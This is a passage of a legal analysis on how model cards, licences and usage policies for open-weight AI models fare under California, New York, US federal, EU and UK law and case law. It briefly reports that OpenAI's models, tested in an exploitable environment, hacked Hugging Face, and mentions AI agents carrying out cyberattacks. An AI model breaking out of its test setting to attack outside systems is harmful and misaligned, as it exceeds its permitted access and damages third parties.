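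The original Act relied on providers' licences to keep the marking feature in place. Henderson and Lemley criticised the legislature for relying on licence terms that no court had tested. They wrote that if providers can't enforce those terms, the mandate is "a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply".

Suppose a developer released an image generator under Apache 2.0, with code that marks every picture, and someone else deleted that code and uploaded the modified generator. Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to keep the marking code, so the developer would have needed a separate agreement to require it. The developer would also have had to revoke that user's licence, although Apache 2.0 is irrevocable.

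Henderson and Lemley's criticism doesn't fully account for the state's own power to enforce the Act's order to stop using the system. But that order applied only after a revocation, and C could have argued that A had no power to revoke.

In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. SB 1000, a bill already before the legislature, still required providers to end the licences of people who broke the rules. The coalition said this conflicted with open-source licences, which developers rely on because nobody can withdraw them. It proposed following the EU's code on AI-generated content, under which it said documenting best practices for downstream users is enough.

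Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software. Kühn pointed out that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms, so a provider could add one that met California's requirements, and argued that widely used AI systems were not free software anyway. WITNESS (2026), the human rights organisation that had commented on Europe's code, found this persuasive and called licence termination a necessary tool.

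Kühn's first point shows that a provider could comply only by giving up the plain permissive licence that developers want. The added term might also conflict with Apache 2.0, as Chae and colleagues read it. Kühn's second point was reasonable for the services the original Act covered, which had more than a million monthly users. But SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the law would also apply to small open models.

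The final version of SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes how the law replaced the revocation rule.

| | Original Act | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Which providers it covers | Those whose system has over one million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California | Anyone who produces a system that is publicly accessible in California |
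| What the provider gives licensees | A contract term requiring them to keep the marking feature | A notice of their duties under the Act |
| If the provider knows a licensee has broken the rules | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's permission or send a notice |
| What the licensee must then do | Stop using the system | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it within 96 hours, and report back |
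| If the licensee does not report back or comply | The state can ask a court to intervene | The provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General |

A can now keep Apache 2.0 and put the first notice in the documentation. If A learns that C has removed the marks, A can send C a second notice instead of trying to revoke an irrevocable licence. A doesn't have to monitor C or search for people like D. This is close to what GitHub's coalition wanted, although A must still act on what it knows and may have to report C to the state.

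The duty to fix the system comes from the statute, so C doesn't have to agree to A's terms for it to apply. C may also be a provider itself. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post about the August draft, warned that the Act would apply to anyone who uploads a modified image model that people in California can download. Deleting A's licence and model card doesn't change these duties.

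Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls. The new rule mostly follows this principle, since A has to act only when it knows about a violation by a licensee it can identify. Slater describes a similar correction to a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Lawmakers had assumed that every operating system has a company and user accounts behind it. After open-source developers objected, lawmakers exempted people who distribute software under licences that let others copy, share and modify it.

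SB 1000 doesn't settle whether most providers of open-weight models can legally publish them in California. Providers must make the hidden marks permanent or extremely difficult to remove "to the extent technically feasible", as Morrison Foerster puts it, but according to the blog post, anyone with the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon. It seems more likely that the feasibility exception excuses these providers than that the law bars them from publishing, because the legislature wrote rules for licensees who modify a system.

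The Act also now requires a provider to offer a free tool that lets people check a recording by uploading it or entering its web address, although the provider can direct them to another company's tool. The contact address that Microsoft gave for checking VibeVoice's watermark would not meet this requirement.

From 1 January 2027, platforms that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly host any that leave out the required marks. This gives Hugging Face a reason to ask developers whether their models add marks, and perhaps to reject those who don't answer. The blog post predicts that platforms will use crude filters or block users by location, and assumes that they face fines of $5,000 per violation. But Morgan Lewis doesn't list these platforms among the companies that state authorities can fine under the Act.

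### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which addresses severe risks by requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). The act applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, a thousand times the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

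Under SB 53, a covered developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report giving the model's intended uses, any general restrictions or conditions on its use, the languages it supports, its types of output and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a model card, so the law makes part of that voluntary document mandatory.

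The law doesn't require a developer to restrict any use. A company that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can report that it imposes no use restrictions, if that is true. If it also publishes a list of things users "may not" do, as Ai2 does, it has to decide whether to report that list as restrictions or as advice. Its report could help a downstream developer who can't tell whether to follow the license or the list.

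SB 53 has no general exemption for open models. Its definition of releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing the weights. But many open-weight models were trained with too little computing power for the law to apply. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is well below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For such a model, the EU requires more documentation than California does, unless the provider qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption.

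Covered developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a developer tested a model by training it to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the developer then hid an alarming result in order to release the weights, it could break this rule. A reasonable estimate made in good faith would not break the rule, even if it turned out to be wrong. An exaggerated claim about how often the model refuses to impersonate people would not break it either, because that is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

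Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework. A company decides much of what its framework contains, but the framework is binding once published. The weakness is that a cautious legal department may prefer vague promises that are easy to keep.

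Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI had once opposed California's law, but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state has also adopted standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. Audits could make published safety statements more credible, because outsiders would check them before anything went wrong.

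New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have mattered most for open weights, since a provider can't recall them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to SB 53, which emphasizes publication and reporting. Neither New York nor California requires the provider of an open model to control what people do with their copies.

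### When a voluntary statement becomes deceptive

A false statement in a model card can violate the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, even if no AI law applies. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and whether it would matter to that customer's decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

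These rules apply without an agreement, unlike a use restriction. If A's model card misleads D about the model, the FTC can act against A without showing that D accepted any terms.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found the tool right only 53% of the time on general text, because the underlying model was suited to academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that forbids it from making such claims without reliable evidence. A provider that published the same accuracy figure for an open model could face the same objection if the figure influenced people who used the model commercially. Disclosing the model's limits would have made Workado's claim less misleading, though small print may not correct a prominent false claim.

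States have similar laws. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General accused Pieces Technologies of exaggerating the accuracy of its software, which summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers about the software's intended use, its limitations and known harmful misuses. A good model card contains much the same information, but Texas can enforce the agreement if Pieces fails to provide it.

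Under deception law, claims that regulators can check are riskier for a provider, such as a test score or a statement that it monitors downloaded copies for abuse. Regulators would struggle to disprove a statement that a model "may generate harmful content". Deception law can therefore encourage the vague warnings that help developers least. It also doesn't generally require anyone to publish a model card, which is why SB 53's minimum contents are useful.

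California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public, according to Telecompaper's *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models*. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was predictable because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper supervision in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

The accusation of misleading the public suggests that OpenAI's statements or omissions are part of the case, but the main allegation in Telecompaper's account is about how OpenAI tested its models. The suit does not yet prove that a published safety document can make a company liable. The models in the incident were also not open-weight. If the state does rely on OpenAI's safety statements, however, the same approach could apply to what a provider publishes about its tests of an open model.

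### The intended use of a medical model

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for evidence of that intention in labels, advertising and what the company tells customers, so a company's statements can affect whether its software is regulated as a device. A device may need the FDA's permission before anyone can sell it.

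In 2025, Google released MedGemma, an open-weight version of Gemma for medical text and images. Google describes it in the model card as a starting point for developers, who must adapt and validate it for their own purposes. Google also states that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. This statement supports the view that MedGemma is a development tool rather than a medical device, but it would be less convincing if Google's salespeople told hospitals to use MedGemma for diagnosis.

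Suppose D fine-tunes MedGemma to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and sells the result to hospitals. D's advertising gives the software a diagnostic purpose, so D would normally need the FDA's permission, whatever Google wrote about the original model. Congress has excluded some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. If D instead sold a tool that used MedGemma to schedule appointments, the tool would probably not be a device.

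A hospital could also download MedGemma and adapt it for its own doctors. The FDA would have less evidence of an intended use because nobody would be selling or advertising the adapted model, and the agency generally regulates products rather than how doctors practise medicine. The hospital might therefore use the model on patients without federal review, with only Google's warning that staff need to validate it first.

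## The courts: what warnings and usage policies have counted for

No court appears to have decided whether a model card or usage policy for an open-weight model binds users, or whether it protects the provider when someone uses the model to cause harm. The closest rulings concern trade marks, copyright and hosted services. In one of them, an English court examined who reads a model card and what they learn from it. If an injured person sued, lawyers could only reason from ordinary negligence law, under which the same card could help or hurt the provider's case.

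### Stable Diffusion's model card in the High Court

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a visible watermark on the copies it displays online. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on some of those copies and sometimes produced pictures with an imitation of the watermark. Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. One of the issues Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (High Court, 2025) was whether Stability or the user was responsible for the imitation watermarks.

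Stability relied partly on its model cards, which stated that Stable Diffusion was not trained to produce "factual or true representations of people or events", so using it for that was out of scope. Stability argued that someone who typed "news photo" would know this and would not hold the company responsible for the result. It also pointed to terms that made users responsible for their own images.

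Smith considered what users would have read. Trade mark law uses the standard of an "average consumer", a hypothetical customer who is reasonably careful. She found that a technically skilled person who downloaded the model would probably read the card, because it helps users choose a model and get good results from it. The same person probably would not read the licence, because it was behind a link, its terms were "extremely dense", and the page had no instruction to read or accept it. People who used Stability's website, DreamStudio, had to accept the terms and would at least have skimmed them, but they were unlikely to remember the details.

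On this view, more people read the model card, which is not binding, than read the licence. The finding is about a hypothetical consumer, and Smith based it largely on how the pages were laid out, so it doesn't show how many people actually read a card. The studies of Hugging Face did not measure that either. The finding does suggest that a provider should put its most important warnings on the card. It also casts doubt on any argument that people who download an ungated model have agreed to its licence, although Smith was not deciding a contract claim.

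The card did not protect Stability. Smith accepted that people who downloaded the model would know that a "news photo" was out of scope, but held that "out of scope use is not misuse". These users had neither asked for nor wanted a watermark. Stability had chosen the training data for the later versions and could have removed watermarked pictures from it. Terms that made users responsible for their images could not change who controlled the watermarks.

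Smith distinguished this from deliberate misuse. Getty's own lawyers had accepted that people who prompt a model for child sexual abuse images are the ones who commit the offence. Stability argued that users should likewise be responsible for watermarks, but Smith replied that a watermark may appear when the user never sought one. A provider sued over deliberate misuse could cite this passage in its favour.

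### Downloaded and hosted versions

Smith found that Stability had more control over images made on its own servers. It scanned prompts there for celebrities' names and filtered harmful pictures before users saw them, whereas people who downloaded the model could change the code and train the model further. But she rejected the argument that users of downloaded copies were wholly responsible for the images they made, because Stability had trained version 2 and later versions and had written the code that people downloaded.

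This reasoning limits what a provider can achieve by telling developers that safety is their job, as OpenAI does in the gpt-oss model card. A developer can add a filter, but only the provider chose the original training data. However, Smith's test came from trade mark law, and a court hearing a negligence claim would not have to use it.

The earliest public version of Stable Diffusion had a different legal position because researchers at CompVis, a Munich university group, had published the weights on their own Hugging Face and GitHub pages. Stability had paid for the computing power, announced the release and linked to the files. Getty had not argued that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, and Smith held that funding, assistance and links did not make Stability directly liable for downloads from those pages.

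Two weeks before that release, an engineer who apparently worked at Hugging Face suggested giving the academic model and Stability's service different names. He wrote that if someone made "horrible things" with a purely academic model, one could point to the warnings on its card, which would be harder if the commercial service had the same name. He described this as public relations advice rather than legal advice, but it shows that people involved in the release had already thought of the card as a possible defence.

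Getty's victory was narrow. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* describes two images with iStock watermarks identical to Getty's trade marks, and one of a Japanese temple garden with a mark that people might associate with the company. Getty had also claimed that some outputs infringed its copyright, but dropped the claim after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the models in the case. Neither step would have stopped someone from using the same prompts on a downloaded copy.

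Getty also argued that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs, which Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. This claim depended on downloads, since people who use a hosted model never receive the weights. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Smith held that making the weights available to people in the UK, who then downloaded them, counted as importation. Getty still lost because the weights did not contain its images and so were not an infringing copy. If they had been, Smith would have found that Stability knew or had reason to know it, partly because of internal messages about the watermarks. A model card that described unlicensed training data could help prove the same kind of knowledge.

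The following month, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. If Getty wins, a provider could be liable for offering weights to people in the UK even if it trained the model lawfully elsewhere. No usage policy could prevent that, because the claim doesn't depend on what users do with the model.

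### Copies inside the weights

In November 2025, a Munich court took a different view of what weights can contain. It ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German music rights society, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that the memorised text counted as a copy. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what the models produced, because simple prompts were enough to bring out the lyrics.

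GEMA won a second case, against the music generator Suno, in July 2026. According to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, GEMA's testers gave Suno the lyrics, titles and styles of well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but none of the music. They repeated this 4 to 176 times per song and submitted one recognisable result for each. The court inferred that the melodies and harmonies were stored in the weights, and held that the model files on German servers were themselves infringing copies. It limited this holding to six works and two versions of the model, and noted that not all models memorise their training data.

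The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs, whereas GEMA set out to prove that the models contained the songs. Higher courts could overturn both Munich decisions, which come from a court of first instance.

OpenAI and Suno ran these models on servers, so the court did not consider open weights. If its reasoning were applied to open weights, each download of a model that had memorised a song would be another copy of that song. In the earlier example, A, B and C could all infringe copyright by sharing the files, even if nobody prompted the model for music. An Apache licence from A would not help them, because A cannot permit copying of a song that someone else owns. The copyright warning that the EU's Code of Practice requires of open-source providers would not help either, because it addresses what users generate.

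### A provider's intent

American artists have tried a different argument, that Stability distributed Stable Diffusion to help other people infringe copyright. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California let this claim proceed in August 2024. The artists cited a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed an enormous collection of images into a small file that could recreate them. The judge thought it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement. He had to assume at that stage that the artists' factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Stability had induced infringement.

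The Supreme Court made such claims harder to prove in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court held that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The copyright owner can show intent by proving that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

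Cox's customer agreement prohibited infringement, and the company had sent warnings, suspended service and closed some accounts. The Court treated these steps as evidence that Cox had discouraged infringement, although the record companies complained that Cox rarely cut anyone off. No American court has come closer to giving weight to the kind of documents that model providers publish. A usage policy that forbids infringement, like Meta's for Llama, could help show that the provider did not intend it, even if the policy binds nobody. The one-sentence policy for gpt-oss might do the same, since "all applicable law" includes copyright law.

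But an open-weight provider can't suspend a user as Cox could, so it would have to rely more on its written policy. That policy would be weak evidence if the provider's advertising contradicted it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that two file-sharing companies could be liable for their users' infringement, partly because they had courted former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music. The artists suing Stability likewise rely on what its chief executive told the public. *Cox* is a copyright case, and doesn't decide what a provider owes someone injured with its model's help.

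### The websites San Francisco sued

In *People v. Sol Ecom* (2024), the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used modified open models to turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nude images. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The defendants included companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia. The City Attorney did not sue the developers of the original models or the platforms that hosted the weights.

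In June 2025 one of the companies, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties and to stop running such sites. By then, ten of the sites had gone offline or were blocking visitors from California. The case against the other operators continued. The settlement produced no ruling on the developers' responsibility, and the models' licence terms played no visible part in it.

A woman named St. Clair made the opposite choice, suing xAI but not the users of its chatbot. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) reports that she alleges the chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Because xAI hosts the chatbot, it could have refused the requests or closed accounts, an argument that the victims of the San Francisco websites could not have made against the developer of a downloaded model.

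One of her claims is failure to warn, alleging that the company did not tell people about a danger in its product. It is hard to see how a warning would have helped her, since the users already knew what they were asking for and she was not using the chatbot. Someone suing the provider of an open model over deliberate misuse would face the same difficulty.

### A negligence claim against an open-model provider

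Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main basis for holding AI developers liable, because it is flexible enough to cover models with many uses. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury.

Suppose A publishes an open-weight language model under Apache 2.0, with a card saying that the model is not intended for diagnosis and often gets medical facts wrong. D builds a symptom checker on the model. The checker tells a patient that chest pain is harmless, and the patient stays at home and has a heart attack. The patient, who has never heard of A, sues both D and A, and each side could use A's card to support its case.

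| Question for the court | How A could use the card | How the patient could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the injury foreseeable? | A looked for risks and reported what it found | A knew the model gave bad medical answers |
| Was the warning adequate? | A told developers not to use the model for diagnosis | The warning was vague, hard to find or at odds with A's advertising |
| Would a better warning have prevented the injury? | D read the warning and ignored it | D's copy came without the card, as A could have expected |
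| Was it reasonable to release the model? | A tested it and weighed the risks | A saw the danger and published weights it could not recall |

**Duty.** Privity stops A from enforcing its usage policy against D, but D's patient does not need a contract with A to sue it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car maker over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In most states, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people it might injure.

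Courts can still limit the duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the same New York court refused to hold handgun makers responsible to people shot with illegally obtained guns. It required better evidence that the makers were a direct link in the chain of events and could realistically have prevented the shootings. A would argue that it was just as far removed from the patient. The patient would answer that D used the model openly, for a purpose A had anticipated.

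Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and property, and is much less likely to cover purely financial or emotional loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to such losses when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Without that change, someone who loses their savings to a chatbot's fraud may have no negligence claim, even if the developer was careless.

To prove **foreseeability**, the patient has to show that a reasonable developer would have expected this general kind of harm, and A's card is strong evidence of that. Leaving the risk off the card would not protect A, because courts also consider what A should have known. Other providers' cards, published research and earlier incidents could all show that the danger was well known.

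If A corrects its card after the injury, the patient usually can't use the correction to prove that A was careless. American courts exclude evidence of later safety measures when it is offered as proof of carelessness, so that defendants are not afraid to take them. Likewise, someone injured by an early copy of VibeVoice would have trouble using Microsoft's withdrawal of the model as proof of negligence. The statement about impersonation on the original card came before any injury, so this rule would not exclude it.

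**Adequacy.** A good warning is specific about the danger and reaches people who can act on it. "Not intended for diagnosis" is better than "may generate harmful content", but D might ask whether a symptom checker counts as diagnosis. A would be in a weaker position if it touted high scores on a medical test in the next paragraph of its model card, as OpenAI does.

It may not matter that the patient never saw the card, because a manufacturer can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable intermediary to pass on a warning or take precautions. Drug makers, for example, usually warn doctors rather than patients. A could argue that it warned D, and that only D could add a doctor's review or tell patients about the risk. The argument depends on whether A could reasonably expect D to receive the warning. Studies of Hugging Face show that documents often disappear when people share models, so a court might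 ask why A relied on a text file that anyone could delete.

**Causation.** If D read the warning and built the product anyway, a clearer warning would probably have changed nothing, so the patient would have a weak case against A for failure to warn and a strong case against D. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which would help the patient if A's card had said nothing about medicine.

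If D got the model from C without the card, D can truthfully say that it knew of no warning. But A had published one, and C had removed it. The patient would then need to argue that A should have delivered the warning some other way, for instance by training the model to tell users to see a doctor. Further training could remove that behaviour, but any unmodified copy of the model would still have it.

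**Deliberate misuse.** Suppose A's model copies voices, and a fraudster uses it to imitate a woman begging her elderly father for money. He rushes out to deliver it and has a serious accident. No warning on A's model card would have stopped the fraudster, so the father would have to argue that A was careless to release the model at all, or to release it without better safeguards.

A would reply that the fraudster's crime, not the release, caused the accident. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. If the model card names telephone fraud as a likely misuse, that would help the father show that this exception applies. He would still have to prove that A acted unreasonably. The court could weigh the model's benefits against its dangers, and consider whether other models could have been used to do the same harm and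 whether A could have chosen a safer design. Preset voices, which Microsoft later adopted for VibeVoice-Realtime, might be such a design.

**Disclaimers.** Apache 2.0 and MIT both state that the provider gives no warranty and accepts no liability for damages. These clauses may help A against D, who used the model under the licence, but they don't bind the patient or the father, who never agreed to it. A also can't easily argue that the patient or the father accepted the risk, because neither knew about it.

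Claimants can also sue under product liability law, which in some cases does not require proof of carelessness. A provider would probably reply that weights are information rather than a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a guidebook, because the claim was about the book's ideas. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the chatbot Character.AI to proceed after a teenager's suicide. She also let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped build it into the chatbot. A provider that only posts weights online does not help build anyone's product, which would be a good reason to treat it differently from Google.

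When a model card can be used as evidence against the developer that wrote it, the developer has a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose them. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can discourage this work, although society depends on developers to do it. A claimant could, for example, use OpenAI's research on making gpt-oss dangerous as evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that governments or independent experts need powers to make sure developers examine the risks before anyone is hurt.

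### Whether open-source providers deserve protection

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, criticises an assumption behind much of this debate, that an open-source release brings automatic immunity. Choi traces the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from suits by people they had injured. A hospital that treats the poor still has to take care, and Choi argues that a company that gives away a model should too. On this view, critics who argue about whether a model is really "open source" are focusing on the wrong question, because the label should not determine liability.

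Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Model developers control training, testing and the decision to release. Product builders decide what data and tools a model can reach and when a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert points out that the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site uses its code.

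Choi and Buytaert disagree less than they seem to. Choi asks for reasonable care, which doesn't make a developer liable for everything that follows a release, and Buytaert doesn't ask for immunity. In the symptom checker case, both could accept that D bears most of the blame and that A should answer for any careless testing or misleading card.

They are more likely to diverge over the voice model. Under a control test, A could benefit from giving up control, because it could say that it had no power to stop the fraudster once it had published weights that it can't monitor or recall. Buytaert answers that A controlled the decision to release the model, and he accepts that the release may be the last moment when anyone can prevent a catastrophe. But he would rarely let a government block a release, and his threshold of mass casualties or comparable damage excludes ordinary fraud. The father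 has a better chance in court under Choi's approach, which depends on whether A took reasonable care with the release and doesn't require a catastrophe.

### New liability rules in the United States

Since January 2026, California has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A could not argue that the model acted autonomously when it called the patient's chest pain harmless. A could still argue that it could not have foreseen the injury, or that D caused it by ignoring the warning, so the card would remain important. Because the rule covers people who modify a model, C and D could not use the defence either.

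The AI LEAD Act, which US senators introduced in September 2025, would apply traditional product liability to AI developers nationwide. According to the National Law Review, injured individuals, groups of them, and federal or state attorneys general could sue for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. Companies that deploy AI systems could also be liable if they misused one and injured someone. Under the Act, a claimant could argue that a precise statement on a model card, such as an error rate, was a warranty that the model failed to meet. The provider would probably answer that its licence disclaimed all warranties.

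More recently, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents. For open-weight models, the effect would depend on whether developers were liable for modified copies and whether a published warning counted as a defence.

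### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost only money to a voice-cloning scam could not use it.

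Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if the developer made or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A non-profit like Ai2 would normally qualify. It is less clear that Google and OpenAI would, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Google invited developers using Gemma 4 to move to its paid cloud service as their needs grew, which a claimant could cite as evidence of a business purpose. It is also unclear whether courts will treat a file of weights as software or as mere information. The directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code.

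The exemption doesn't cover companies that build commercial products with open software. If A is exempt and D sells a symptom checker in Germany, D is liable to the patient for defects in A's model as well as in its own code. D is liable even if A released the model before December 2026, as long as D puts its product on the market after the directive takes effect. D therefore has a strong reason to read A's card and test what it describes, even though the card doesn't bind D.

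Under the directive, a company that isn't exempt can't use a contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, so the liability disclaimers in Apache 2.0 and MIT would have no effect on the patient's claim. Warnings have some effect, because courts must consider a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable uses when deciding how safe it should have been. But according to the directive's recitals, a warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

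Claimants may also obtain evidence beyond the model card. Once a person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A provider's internal test results could then show whether its published warnings matched what it knew.
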